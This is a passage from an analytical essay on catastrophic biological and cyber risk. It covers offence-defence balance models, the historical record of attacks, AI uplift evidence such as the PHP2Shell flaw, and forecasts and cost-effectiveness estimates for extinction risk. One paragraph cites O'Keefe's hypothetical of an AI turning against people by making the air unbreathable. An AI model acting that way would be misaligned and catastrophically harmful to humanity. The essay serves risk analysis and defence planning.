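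Nelson has since criticised the attention paid to lone attackers. In an article quoted in Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, she and Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, argue that concentrating on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves the threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". By contrast, the online essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* places most of the risk with non-state actors, on the grounds that many people would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. The two positions are partly about different times, since a technology that becomes widely available has lost most of its difficult steps.

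In August 2025, the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, published a list of five asymmetries between biological attack and defence, which Turner (2025) summarises in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*. Four favour attackers: pathogens spread faster than people can develop vaccines, causing harm costs less than preventing it, attackers can choose one pathogen while defenders must prepare for over 1,500 known ones, and attackers can tolerate failure. The fifth favours defenders, who have better access to money, tools and knowledge. Turner reports RAND's conclusion that attackers now have a distinct advantage.

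However, these points differ too much in importance for a count of four against one to settle which side has the advantage. Better access to tools and knowledge affects nearly every step of the chain, so it could matter more than several of the others combined. The third point also depends on how the defence works. Vaccines are specific to a disease, but cleaner indoor air would protect people against many airborne diseases, including new ones. The fourth point, that an attacker can fail and try again, holds only if failure does not lead to arrest or use up the money.

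### The record

Successful biological attacks have been very rare. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, counts one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters that killed five people in the United States in 2001. The FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at a US Army laboratory. Such an attacker doesn't fit either end of Sandberg and Nelson's scale well, because he would have acted alone but with skills and materials that a government had provided.

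Even a well-funded group can fail, as Aum Shinrikyo did with biological weapons. The sect had members with scientific training and several years in which the police largely left it alone. In the early 1990s it tried more than once to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo, with no known deaths. It then turned to nerve gas, which killed 13 people and injured thousands on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

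Aum's repeated failures probably had common causes, so they were not independent attempts. Defenders also learned very little from them, because hardly anyone noticed the biological attacks at the time. The public found out about them only after the subway attack had led to mass arrests.

Olvera interviewed people with long laboratory experience and offers two explanations for why such attacks are rare: biological weapons are hard to make, and they are bad weapons. Nobody can aim a contagious disease or control when it spreads, and an attacker who vaccinated their own side first would give the plan away. Someone with an ordinary political or military goal will nearly always do better with a bomb or a gun.

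The second explanation is convincing for ordinary terrorists and governments, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants to kill everybody, because a weapon that spreads beyond anyone's control suits that aim. The first explanation covers both kinds of attacker, but only while the difficulty lasts. The essay on catastrophic biological risk attributes the past rarity of attacks mostly to technological limits, and therefore predicts that the danger will grow as those limits weaken.

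How much the difficulty reduces E is very uncertain. Olvera asked two experts how many people in the United States could misuse the genetic sequence of a virus. Matt Sharkey of RAND estimated 6,000 to 10,000 in universities, and perhaps one and a half to three times as many including the private sector. Michael Montague started with 400,000 to 700,000 people but applied stricter tests of knowledge, equipment and long unsupervised access, which left one in 10,000, or 40 to 70 people. The two disagreed mainly about how hard one laboratory step is and whether anyone would notice a person working at night. Both were estimating how many people could misuse a sequence, and ending civilisation would take much more. Even so, Montague's estimate is more than 2,500 times smaller than the 180,000 authors Sotos used, though Sotos counted authors worldwide.

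The record is too short to settle the matter. Even if ten independent attempts had all failed, each could have had about a 26% chance of success, since ten failures in a row would then happen about one time in twenty. There have also been too few serious attempts at mass killing, especially by capable people, to show what would happen if E rose.

In 2002 the astronomer Martin Rees predicted that bioterror or a biological accident would cause a million casualties in a single event, within a six-month period beginning no later than the end of 2020. The psychologist Steven Pinker bet money against him. COVID-19 then caused far more than a million casualties, but who won the bet depends on whether the virus escaped from a laboratory or passed from animals to people without a laboratory's involvement, which remains in dispute.

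If a laboratory accident proved Rees right, it would be poor evidence about terrorists. Researchers who collect or alter a virus complete many of the steps an attacker would need to, but for legitimate reasons, with public money and no need to hide. A single mistake could then release the virus.

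## Whether growing investment favours attack or defence

A tool that removes steps for attackers often helps defenders too. Laboratory methods for altering a virus can also produce a vaccine, and a program that finds flaws in software is useful to both intruders and the software's developer. If both sides keep getting better tools and spending more, it matters which side gains more.

Scholars of war define the *offence-defence balance* as the cost of carrying out an attack relative to the cost of preventing it. It applies to a particular conflict and a particular goal. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1, which favours defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that such a ratio implies $6 million would be just enough to defeat $2 million, which often isn't true.

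A border wall is a simple example of how growing investment can favour defence. A complete wall costs twice as much as one that covers half the border, but it is far more than twice as effective, because an attacker can walk round the half wall. Partly because of the cost, France had not extended the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, and in 1940 the German army went round it. If both countries had had twice the resources, France might have done noticeably better.

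### Attack first, defence later

To allow for this, Garfinkel and Dafoe use a *contest success function*, F(A, D), which gives the success an attacker can expect after investing A against a defender who has invested D. One such function is the rule in Clark and Konrad's model of many fronts, where each side's chance of winning a front is its share of the spending there. Under that rule, doubling both sides' spending leaves their chances unchanged, but Garfinkel and Dafoe were interested in conflicts where it would change them.

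Their first case is a ground invasion. Suppose a front has ten places to attack, each defender can hold off two attackers, and no more than 1,000 troops can usefully fight for one side in one place. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. If each side has 1,000 troops, the attacker sends all of them to one place, where they meet 100 defenders, and 800 get through. With 2,000 on each side, the attacker sends 1,000 to each of two places, and 1,200 get through in total. But with 5,000 on each side, every place has 500 defenders, enough to stop the 1,000 attackers who can fight there, so nobody gets through.

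When both sides add troops, the attacker benefits at first, because thin defences leave gaps. Later the defender benefits, because the front has a limited length and the extra troops close those gaps. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in the search for "zero days", which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. If a system has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them while the defender independently finds D, the attacker can expect to hold A(N − D)/N flaws that the defender has missed.

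If a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and defender each independently have the same chance s of finding any given flaw, the chance that the attacker finds a given flaw and the defender misses it is s(1 − s). The expected number of unpatched flaws the attacker holds is therefore 100s(1 − s), and the chance of holding at least one is 1 − (1 − s(1 − s))^100.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Unpatched flaws the attacker can expect to hold | Chance of holding at least one |
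|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 63% |
| 50% | 25 | practically certain |
| 90% | 9 | 99.99% |
| 99% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 1% |

The two right-hand columns differ on when more investment starts to help the defender. The expected number of flaws the attacker holds begins to fall once both sides find more than half of all flaws. The chance that the attacker holds at least one, shown in the last column, barely moves until both sides find well over 90%, and is still about 99% when they find 95%. The expected number is a reasonable guide to how much trouble a company faces if it can repair the damage, but the chance of at least one flaw is the more relevant measure for a threat that needs only one success.

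The shift in the defender's favour comes even later if there are more flaws. With 10,000 flaws, finding 99.9% of them would still leave the attacker with about ten. But the two sides' searches may be related. Garfinkel and Dafoe note that the flaws found by different automated tools might overlap more than those found by different human experts. This would favour the defender, because a flaw that both sides find is no use to the attacker.

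The pattern is not universal. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce it. Full protection at any one point must stop an attack there. The defender must eventually have enough resources to fully protect every point. Before that, the attacker must be able to find gaps. The attack as a whole must succeed if it succeeds at any point, and fail otherwise.

Missile defence probably doesn't meet the second condition, because interceptors miss and interfere with each other. If each interceptor has a 90% chance of stopping its missile, an average of one missile gets through when ten are fired against ten interceptors, and a hundred get through when a thousand are fired against a thousand. More investment on both sides therefore favours the attacker.

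A defender who can outspend the attacker is in a better position. With three interceptors for every missile, and independent misses, each missile has a one in a thousand chance of getting through, so the chance that at least one of ten does is 1%. Against a thousand missiles, five interceptors each would keep the chance at 1%. The number of attacks has gone up a hundredfold, while the protection needed against each one has not even doubled. (If one trick fools all five interceptors, the extra ones are wasted.)

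### Where the model stops applying

The software model treats finding a flaw as fixing it. In practice, somebody has to write the repair, and then everyone who uses the software has to install it. Suppose both sides have found all 100 flaws, which in the model leaves the attacker no way in. If each repair has a 1% chance of still being missing from a particular computer when the attack comes, independently of the others, the attacker has a 63% chance of getting in, the same as when the defender finds only 99% of the flaws.

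The model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the contest. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, observe that real systems keep changing and that even repairs can introduce new flaws. Their main objection is that the theory assumes defenders respond to danger by investing, and many do not. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year.

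Murphy and Stone think this neglect has often been fairly sensible. Skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets, so an unremarkable company with old software could expect them to leave it alone. If AI makes attacks much cheaper, that company becomes worth attacking. Large technology firms may then be moving into the part of the curve that favours defence while many of their customers are still in the part that favours attack, or have barely started investing. For ordinary crime, this means losses would be uneven. But if a single neglected laboratory or power station could let somebody end civilisation, strong defences at other organisations would not prevent it.

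Some threats have no fix, so they fail the first of the four conditions. If nobody can stop a pathogen once it is loose, discovering it before an attacker does protects no one, and may create another copy of the instructions for making it. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to future work. Mirror bacteria would be a hard case for their model, because learning how the bacteria evade immune systems would not repair those immune systems.

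### Six centuries of technological change

These arguments are theoretical, and the writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks history gives reason to doubt predictions of a large shift. The cost of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten million since the 1970s, yet viruses and ransomware have never threatened a large share of the online economy. Somebody told in 1970 that terrorists would one day carry that much computing power in their pockets might have expected computer security to collapse. The American military's cybersecurity budget rose by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, faster than the economy grew but roughly in line with the part of it that had moved online.

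Tabarrok's longest series is the share of the world's people who died in war each year from 1400 to 2013. It varies widely but has almost no long-run trend. The rate was about the same in 1640, when people fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and aircraft. His third series is the cost of reading a human genome, which has fallen about a millionfold without any noticeable change in the number of biological attacks or the harm they do.

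His explanation is that attackers usually have to defend themselves too. An invading army has to hold the territory it takes, and hackers need good security of their own, so a technology that helps attack may not change who wins. In *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, Tabarrok adds that defenders adapt. Accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot a president, so the Secret Service bought armoured cars and bulletproof glass. If $10,000 worth of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will pay for any defence that costs less than the carrier. On this view, forecasts that assume defenders won't adapt give an upper limit on the damage.

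That is a good reason to distrust many alarming forecasts, but it helps much less with a one-success technology. The worst case is then the loss of everything, and the argument does not guarantee that an affordable defence exists. Adaptation also tends to follow a loss. The Secret Service gave the presidential car a permanent roof and armour after a rifleman killed John F. Kennedy in 1963. One reader replied to Tabarrok that opponents stay in balance when the advantage shifts more slowly than they adapt, and that a large, fast shift could leave no chance to adapt.

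The lawyer Cullen O'Keefe wrote a longer reply. He agreed that people use the idea of an offence-defence balance too loosely, but objected that deaths in war do not measure it. The First World War killed enormous numbers of people partly because defence was so strong that the fighting dragged on. Changes in territory might be a better guide, since easy conquest should leave fewer and larger states. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30% of the world's land, and O'Keefe is confident that the four strongest groups of 100,000 years ago controlled less than 1%. (That trend must have other causes as well, such as farming and writing.)

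He also argued that the long-run average is the wrong measure because a temporary advantage can cause a permanent loss. Stronger neighbours have conquered or wiped out many peoples, and it made no difference to those peoples that the conqueror's advantage later faded.

Tabarrok's explanation also depends on attackers having something to protect. O'Keefe, writing about AI systems that might turn against people, gave the crude example of an AI making the air unbreathable, which would not harm an AI that no longer needed human workers. The explanation also doesn't cover a human attacker who wants everyone to die, including himself.

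O'Keefe's last point is that years in which war killed more than 100 in every 100,000 people do not appear in the data before 1600, but come several times a century afterwards. If the worst cases matter most, this rising maximum is more important than a flat average. One reader answered that early wars may have been just as deadly for the countries that fought them, and that what changed was how many countries fought at once. If so, the rising peaks reflect correlation more than deadlier weapons. That is hardly reassuring, because an existential catastrophe would have to strike everywhere at the same time. Still, O'Keefe notes that past wars have barely killed 1% of humanity, so the record does not make a much larger war likely.

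Another problem with using any such record is that people can look back only over a past that left survivors. If a thousand planets each had a civilisation with a 20% chance of destroying itself every century, about 260 civilisations would be left after six centuries. Historians in all of them would find no extinction in their archives, just as historians on a perfectly safe planet would.

This selection effect removes only extinctions from the record. Survivors could still count disasters that killed a tenth or a third of humanity. If attacks that kill everyone are the extreme end of a range that includes smaller attacks, then the scarcity of smaller attacks is evidence, and Tabarrok can fairly use it. But it is weak evidence about a technology that nobody has invented yet. The genome series is weak for a similar reason, because reading DNA is only a small part of making a weapon, and small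 groups have been able to afford sequencing for only a short time.

### More than one balance

A 2026 essay in the newsletter The Course Correct argues that both sides of this debate are wrong to assume a single offence-defence balance that either stays stable or shifts. Even between the same two countries, the balance depends on the attacker's goal. In its example, Countryland would have to spend three times as much as Nationplace spends on defence to seize half of Nationplace, which is mountainous, a ratio of 3:1. If Countryland wanted the whole country, the ratio might be only 1:1, because Nationplace has too few people to defend all of it.

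The balance also depends on who attacks. Countryland is exposed and Nationplace has built its forces for attack, so when Nationplace attacks the ratio is 1:6, which strongly favours offence. Multiplying this by the 3:1 ratio for an attack by Countryland gives what the essay calls the compound balance, 3/1 × 1/6, or 1:2. A figure below one means that both countries do better to attack than to wait, even though Countryland is at a disadvantage in attack, because its disadvantage in defence is greater.

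Improving a defence can also move the danger somewhere else. In the essay's example, Countryland builds a wall that raises the second ratio from 1:6 to 1:1, so the compound balance with Nationplace becomes a comfortable 3:1. But a third country, Stateground, has a stock of contagious weapons that it has never used for fear that the disease would come back across the border. The wall removes that fear. If the balance between Countryland and Stateground then falls to 1:50, the geometric mean of the two balances is about 1:4.

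The countries and numbers are invented, so the example shows only that such a reversal is possible. The essay also acknowledges that averaging may not be the right method. If the contagious weapon could end civilisation, Countryland's strong position against Nationplace would not make up for it, and only the worst ratio would matter. The problem of reversed roles matters much less for the attackers in Sotos's model. The public would not launch a pre-emptive biological attack on a lone bioterrorist, and the essay agrees that the defender's identity is clear in such cases.

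The paper criticises what it calls "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that inventing defensive technologies will by itself make the world safe. It compares this to the "cult of the offensive" before 1914, when European leaders convinced themselves that the next war would be quick and that attacking first would win it. It argues that defensive weapons such as anti-missile systems can make rivals more nervous, and that people worried about catastrophe have focused too much on technology and too little on alliances and political institutions. It still supports some carefully chosen defensive work.

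### The case for speeding up defence

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is the best-known advocate of defensive acceleration, which means developing protective technologies faster so that they are ready before the dangerous ones mature. The Course Correct presents a strong form of the argument before criticising it. People usually make a technology safe by releasing an early version and learning from what goes wrong, but this does not work when the first failure could be a catastrophe. Regulating every desktop machine that makes DNA would be hard, but it would matter less who owned these machines if everyone had quick access to vaccines and treatments.

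This approach has advantages over trying to find the attackers. In Sotos's model, it lowers the share of attempts that succeed, and nobody has to know E or P for it to work. It works against accidents as well as attacks, and clean air or a fast vaccine would be worth having even if nobody ever released an engineered disease. It also does not require the surveillance that Bostrom considered, which carries a risk of tyranny.

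A defence can stop an epidemic without being perfect. An outbreak grows only if each infected person infects more than one other on average. If each would normally infect three, measures that prevent 70% of infections bring that down to 0.9, and the outbreak dies out. To overcome those measures, attackers would have to release something more contagious. If each infected person would normally infect twelve others, the measures would have to prevent about 92% of infections.

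Enough buildings would need to have the equipment before the attack. The equipment also would not protect against some threats, such as mirror bacteria living in the soil.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about defensive acceleration because some technologies, biotechnology in particular, look much easier to turn into weapons than to defend against. That may well be true if the defence depends on vaccines, but it is less obviously true if it depends on cleaner air. Their objection is a reason not to rely on defence alone, but most of Buterin's case still holds for threats that can be defended against.

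### What AI has changed so far

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that AI often favours attack. They argue, as RAND did, that pathogens spread faster than people can develop cures. Power grids and water systems run on software that may go unpatched for years, because nobody can switch the system off or because the firm that wrote it has closed. They also cite the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American plan of the 1980s to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles, which never produced an impenetrable defence. They conclude that people should share a technology widely if it favours defence, but not if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe.

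They do not claim that attackers have the advantage everywhere. They consider frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, fairly secure. This fits the model, since a browser's maker can find flaws, fix them and deliver the fixes within days.

In biology, the best evidence on AI models' skills comes from tests that stand in for weapons work. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. Safeguards are less common in specialised biological tools, and a survey of 375 of them found that only 3% had any.

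It is less clear how much this helps a real attacker. Early trials compared people using AI with people who had only the internet, and found little or no benefit. A later trial found a substantial benefit on tasks resembling the steps to a weapon. An attacker still needs equipment, controlled materials and practical skill. The law also limits what researchers can test. AI has probably raised the chance of success at several of these steps, but nobody has measured well by how much.

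Bengio and colleagues also list defences that AI could improve, including detecting new diseases and developing vaccines and drugs. They do not say which side gains more. But an attacker can act on good advice at once, while a new vaccine has to be tested in trials and then manufactured. So even if AI helps both sides equally with the thinking, the attacker could still be ahead for a time.

The evidence on software is better, and it comes close to showing both halves of Garfinkel and Dafoe's curve. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, and gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes between finding a flaw and working out how to exploit it, both of which an attacker needs to do. On tests that mostly measured exploitation,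 the model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

Its advantage at finding flaws was harder to judge. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, the programme included up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the increase may partly reflect more searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a widely used software tool that experts and earlier AI tools had already searched thoroughly.

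The curl result matches the model's prediction for software near saturation, where few flaws are left for a stronger search to find. The many reports of flaws in other software suggest that most programs are far from that point. But curl is a single well-maintained program, so it is weak evidence that software can reach saturation, and flaws may remain even when a search finds none.

Epoch AI concluded that if such abilities became widely available, people would have to repair flaws much faster to avoid a big increase in successful attacks. Defenders gain time if they get the model first, but perhaps not much. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), published two weeks after Epoch AI's review, discussed a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Uren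 took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer thought it possible to keep malicious people from getting these abilities.

### The race to repair PHP

A software flaw can take weeks to fix after it is found. *PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that in early August 2026, researchers at the security firm Calif, working with an OpenAI model, discovered how to take over computers running PHP, a programming language used by around 70% of the world's websites. A small group kept the flaw secret for about ten weeks while programmers prepared a repair, which changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines of code.

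Information about the flaws began to leak the day before the release. Their reference numbers appeared on internet forums with an exaggerated severity score, and Calif accidentally published a video of its own working attack. The next morning, another firm posted software that already contained the fix, which an attacker could study to identify the flaws. PHP's developers released the emergency fix that day, 21 October.

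Constantin (2026) quotes OpenAI's view that AI had found the problem before attackers did, which in the simple model would have decided the outcome. But Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempted attacks to 17 October, four days before the fix and also before the leaks Pearlman describes. Either word had got out earlier or somebody had found the flaw independently. Attacks rose sharply once the fix was public, and many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

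By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the whole response had been an overreaction. A low damage count would not settle the question, because either a good defence or an exaggerated threat could explain it.

The episode is good evidence of how people behave under this kind of pressure. A fairly small group of well-meaning experts had a strong reason to keep a secret until the release but could not, which is the difficulty Bostrom imagined for Szilard. The defenders had a ten-week start, and somebody still attacked before they had finished. Neither problem is specific to computer flaws, so both should lower confidence in any plan that needs secrecy or universal cooperation to hold for long.

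It is much weaker evidence of how a contest over an irreversible threat would end. PHP's defenders did not have to protect every server. If an attacker took over a thousand of them, their owners could disconnect the machines and restore the data, and other owners could learn from the attack. Developers could also send a single fix to the whole world at almost no cost. By contrast, the first Covid-19 vaccines were approved about eleven months after the virus's genome was published, which was extraordinarily fast for a new disease, and most of the world's people waited longer than that for a dose.

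## How likely such an attack is and what reducing the risk is worth

People can decide how much to spend against an irreversible threat without knowing whether attackers or defenders would win. Under the expected-value method, a measure is worth the reduction it makes in the chance of catastrophe, multiplied by the harm the catastrophe would cause. Estimates of both numbers differ by factors of a hundred or more, so the answer depends heavily on which estimates are used.

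### What extinction would cost

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit made the classic case for treating extinction as far worse than any other disaster. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the larger difference between the first two, but he thought the difference between the last two was very much greater.

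A war that killed 99% of today's population would kill about 7.9 billion people and leave about 80 million survivors, who could rebuild. Killing them too would add only 80 million deaths, but it would also prevent all future lives. Nearly everyone who could ever live may still be to come, because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth may stay habitable for another billion years.

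By Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives, lowering the risk of extinction by one chance in a hundred million is worth a hundred million lives. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, the same reduction is worth 80 lives. Most governments would spend something to save 80 people, but they would put saving a hundred million ahead of almost everything else they do.

### Three estimates of the risk

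In *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) applied this reasoning to biological weapons. They asked whether a biosecurity budget would do more good preventing extinction or preventing ordinary attacks. No attack has ever come close to causing extinction, so they estimated the probability of one that would in three ways and presented the results as first guesses.

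The highest estimate comes from an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause human extinction by 2100, and a 0.05% chance that a natural one would. The participants were probably more worried than most people, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie warn that their answers were likely unreliable.

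Millett and Snyder-Beattie based a much lower estimate on laboratory research with pathogens that could start a pandemic. The consultancy Gryphon Scientific had estimated that accidents in such research in the United States had a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a global pandemic each year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied it by four because they assumed that only a quarter of the research was American. That gave a worldwide risk of 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They also assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would lead to existential catastrophe, so the yearly risk of catastrophe was between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million. They call the one in 10,000 "somewhat arbitrary", but the final estimate is proportional to it.

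Their other low estimate extrapolates from the record of past attacks. The number of deaths in terrorist attacks roughly follows a power law, meaning the chance of an attack killing at least x people falls as a fixed power of x. For chemical and biological terrorism the power is about −0.5, so attacks that kill at least ten times as many people are about a third as common. The chance that an attack kills more than five billion is then (5 × 10^9)^−0.5, or about one in 70,000. If there is one attack a year and a 10% chance that five billion deaths would lead to extinction, the yearly risk of extinction is 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for biological warfare gives 5 in ten million.

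The calculation assumes that the power law holds far beyond the evidence. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, and the calculation extends the law to attacks that kill five billion, a billion times as many. It also assumes that every attack kills at least one person, but only one of the 42 bioterrorist incidents from 1972 to 2014 that Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, which include hoaxes and threats, killed anyone. Counting only the fatal one would cut the terrorism estimate to about a fortieth.

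### The price of a year of life

To compare these risks with ordinary ones, Millett and Snyder-Beattie used the estimated cost of bringing human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards. The World Bank had estimated that this would cost $1.9 to $3.4 billion a year and prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the cost over a century at about $250 billion. They assumed that the programme would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20% but the risk of extinction by only 1%, because anyone who wanted to kill everybody would design the disease to defeat medical defences.

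The cost of saving a year of life is C/(N × L × R), where C is the cost of the programme, N the number of such events expected in a century, L the life-years lost in each, and R the fraction of the risk that the programme removes.

For extinction they took L to be about 10^16 life-years, or roughly ten billion people for 1.6 million years, about as long as *Homo erectus* lasted. Bostrom's 10^16 counts whole lives of about a century each, so their future is only about a hundredth the size of his. Their figure still depends on humanity lasting that long, which Thorstad disputes because other risks would remain. With the survey's 2% risk, the programme saves 0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01, or two trillion life-years on average. At $250 billion, that is 12.5 cents per life-year.

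The table shows the results with future benefits and costs discounted by 0%, 1% or 5% a year.

| Basis of the estimate | Extinction risk per century | Cost per life-year, no discount | 1% discount | 5% discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey | 0.05% to 2% | $0.125 to $5 | $770 to $30,000 | $1,300 to $52,000 |
| Pathogen research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | $31 to $1,600 | $190,000 to $9.7 million | $330,000 to $16 million |
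| Power law | 0.005% to 0.014% | $18 to $50 | $110,000 to $310,000 | $190,000 to $500,000 |

Without discounting, even the highest estimate of $1,600 per life-year saved is far below what the programme costs per life-year against ordinary attacks. Saving a life-year costs at least $250,000 for an attack that kills between 10,000 and 100,000 people, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie expect about once a century, and millions for smaller attacks. They conclude that reducing the risk of extinction is at least a hundred times as cost-effective as standard biosecurity work.

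That comparison leaves out the main reason for having better health systems, which is to stop natural pandemics. The 1918 flu killed more than 50 million people. If one pandemic of that size came each century and the programme prevented 20% of the deaths, it would save ten million lives. At 50 years per life, that is 500 million life-years, at a cost of about $500 each. This is less than the highest undiscounted cost per life-year for reducing extinction risk, but 4,000 times the lowest. The gap of at least a hundredfold therefore applies only to deliberate attacks that kill up to 100,000 people.

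Millett and Snyder-Beattie discount future life-years because most policymakers answer mainly to people alive now, not out of a belief that future people matter less. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a life-year a century from now counts for less than a hundredth of one today, and even at 1% the people of the next millennium hardly count. Discounting therefore reduces the benefit of preventing extinction by a factor of a thousand to a hundred thousand.

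Rich countries usually consider health spending worthwhile if it costs less than $100,000 per life-year in good health. With discounting, the programme meets that standard using the survey's estimates of the risk but not using either of the others, so in those cases ordinary healthcare would be a better use of the money. (The power-law estimate misses the standard only narrowly at 1%.) The table's figures imply that at a 5% discount the programme is worthwhile if the risk of extinction is above about one in 4,000 per century. The paper gives a threshold of 0.0001 a year, which is nearly forty times as high and doesn't fit its own results.

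### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The historical record is not enough to give a reliable probability. Steph Batalis, a biosecurity researcher at Georgetown University, points out in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. Nearly 10,000 people earn PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences every year in the United States alone, and hardly any of them want to hurt anyone.

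More recent estimates therefore come mostly from asking people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 "superforecasters" (people with very good records in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that humans would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert put the chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting experiments. Most participants did not expect that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025.

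Taken literally, the experts' answers now imply a risk of 1.5% a year, but people can be wrong about how a result would change someone's mind. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked a different group of 77 forecasters nearly the same question after o3's result was public, and the median answer was still 0.3%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

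Those forecasters also predicted the result of a laboratory trial. Active Site, a non-profit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in making a virus. Of the novices with access to AI models and the internet, 5.2% completed all three, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. The median forecaster had expected 27% with AI and 12% without it. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the epidemic risk from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and only 5% without it.

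The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is weak evidence about later ones. It also tested beginners, but Richard Moulange argued in the interview with Wiblin that AI gives the most help to people who already have some training. He said that studies of PhD-level biologists had found growing benefits. He put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1 to 2%, and expected it to rise in the following years.

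GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* covers only attackers working alone. In its scenario, AI lets an extra 10% of people with a science or engineering degree make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helps them plan an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, causing an average of 12,000 more deaths a year. This implies that the average epidemic of this kind would kill about 1.4 million people.

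In late 2025, participants in the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a 7% chance that bioengineering would cause a high-consequence event before 2030, or a little under 2% a year. Their question also covered epidemics among animals and plants, which helps explain why the figure is at the high end.

Safeguards could matter about as much as AI capabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI let half of all non-experts make influenza. That estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped people from bypassing their models' safeguards and the law required synthetic DNA sellers to screen customers and orders.

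These forecasts may already be out of date. In September 2025 scientists used an AI model to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and many of the viruses worked when built. A year later Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, argued for putting layered defences in place before anyone shows that AI can help make an effective biological weapon.

### From a pandemic to extinction

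An epidemic that killed 1.4 million people would leave more than 99.98% of humanity alive, so estimating extinction risk from a forecast of epidemics requires an assumption about how often an epidemic would lead to extinction. If one in 10,000 did, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed for pandemics from laboratories, a yearly epidemic risk of 0.3% would imply an extinction risk of about 0.003% per century. A yearly risk of 1.5% would imply about 0.015%. Both are below the risk of one in 4,000 (0.025%) at which their health programme pays for itself when the future is discounted at 5%.

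Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament estimated how likely engineered pathogens are to cause a catastrophe or human extinction by 2100. Williams reports their median forecasts in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* A catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction means that fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| | Catastrophe | Extinction |
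|---|---|---|
| Biorisk experts | 3% | 1% |
| Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% |

The two groups differ by a factor of about four on catastrophe and a hundred on extinction. Dividing each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe gives the implied share of catastrophes that would kill nearly everyone, which is about one in three for the experts and one in eighty for the superforecasters. Most of their disagreement is therefore about whether a terrible pandemic would also reach the people on islands, in refuges and in scattered groups whose survival makes extinction so hard to cause.

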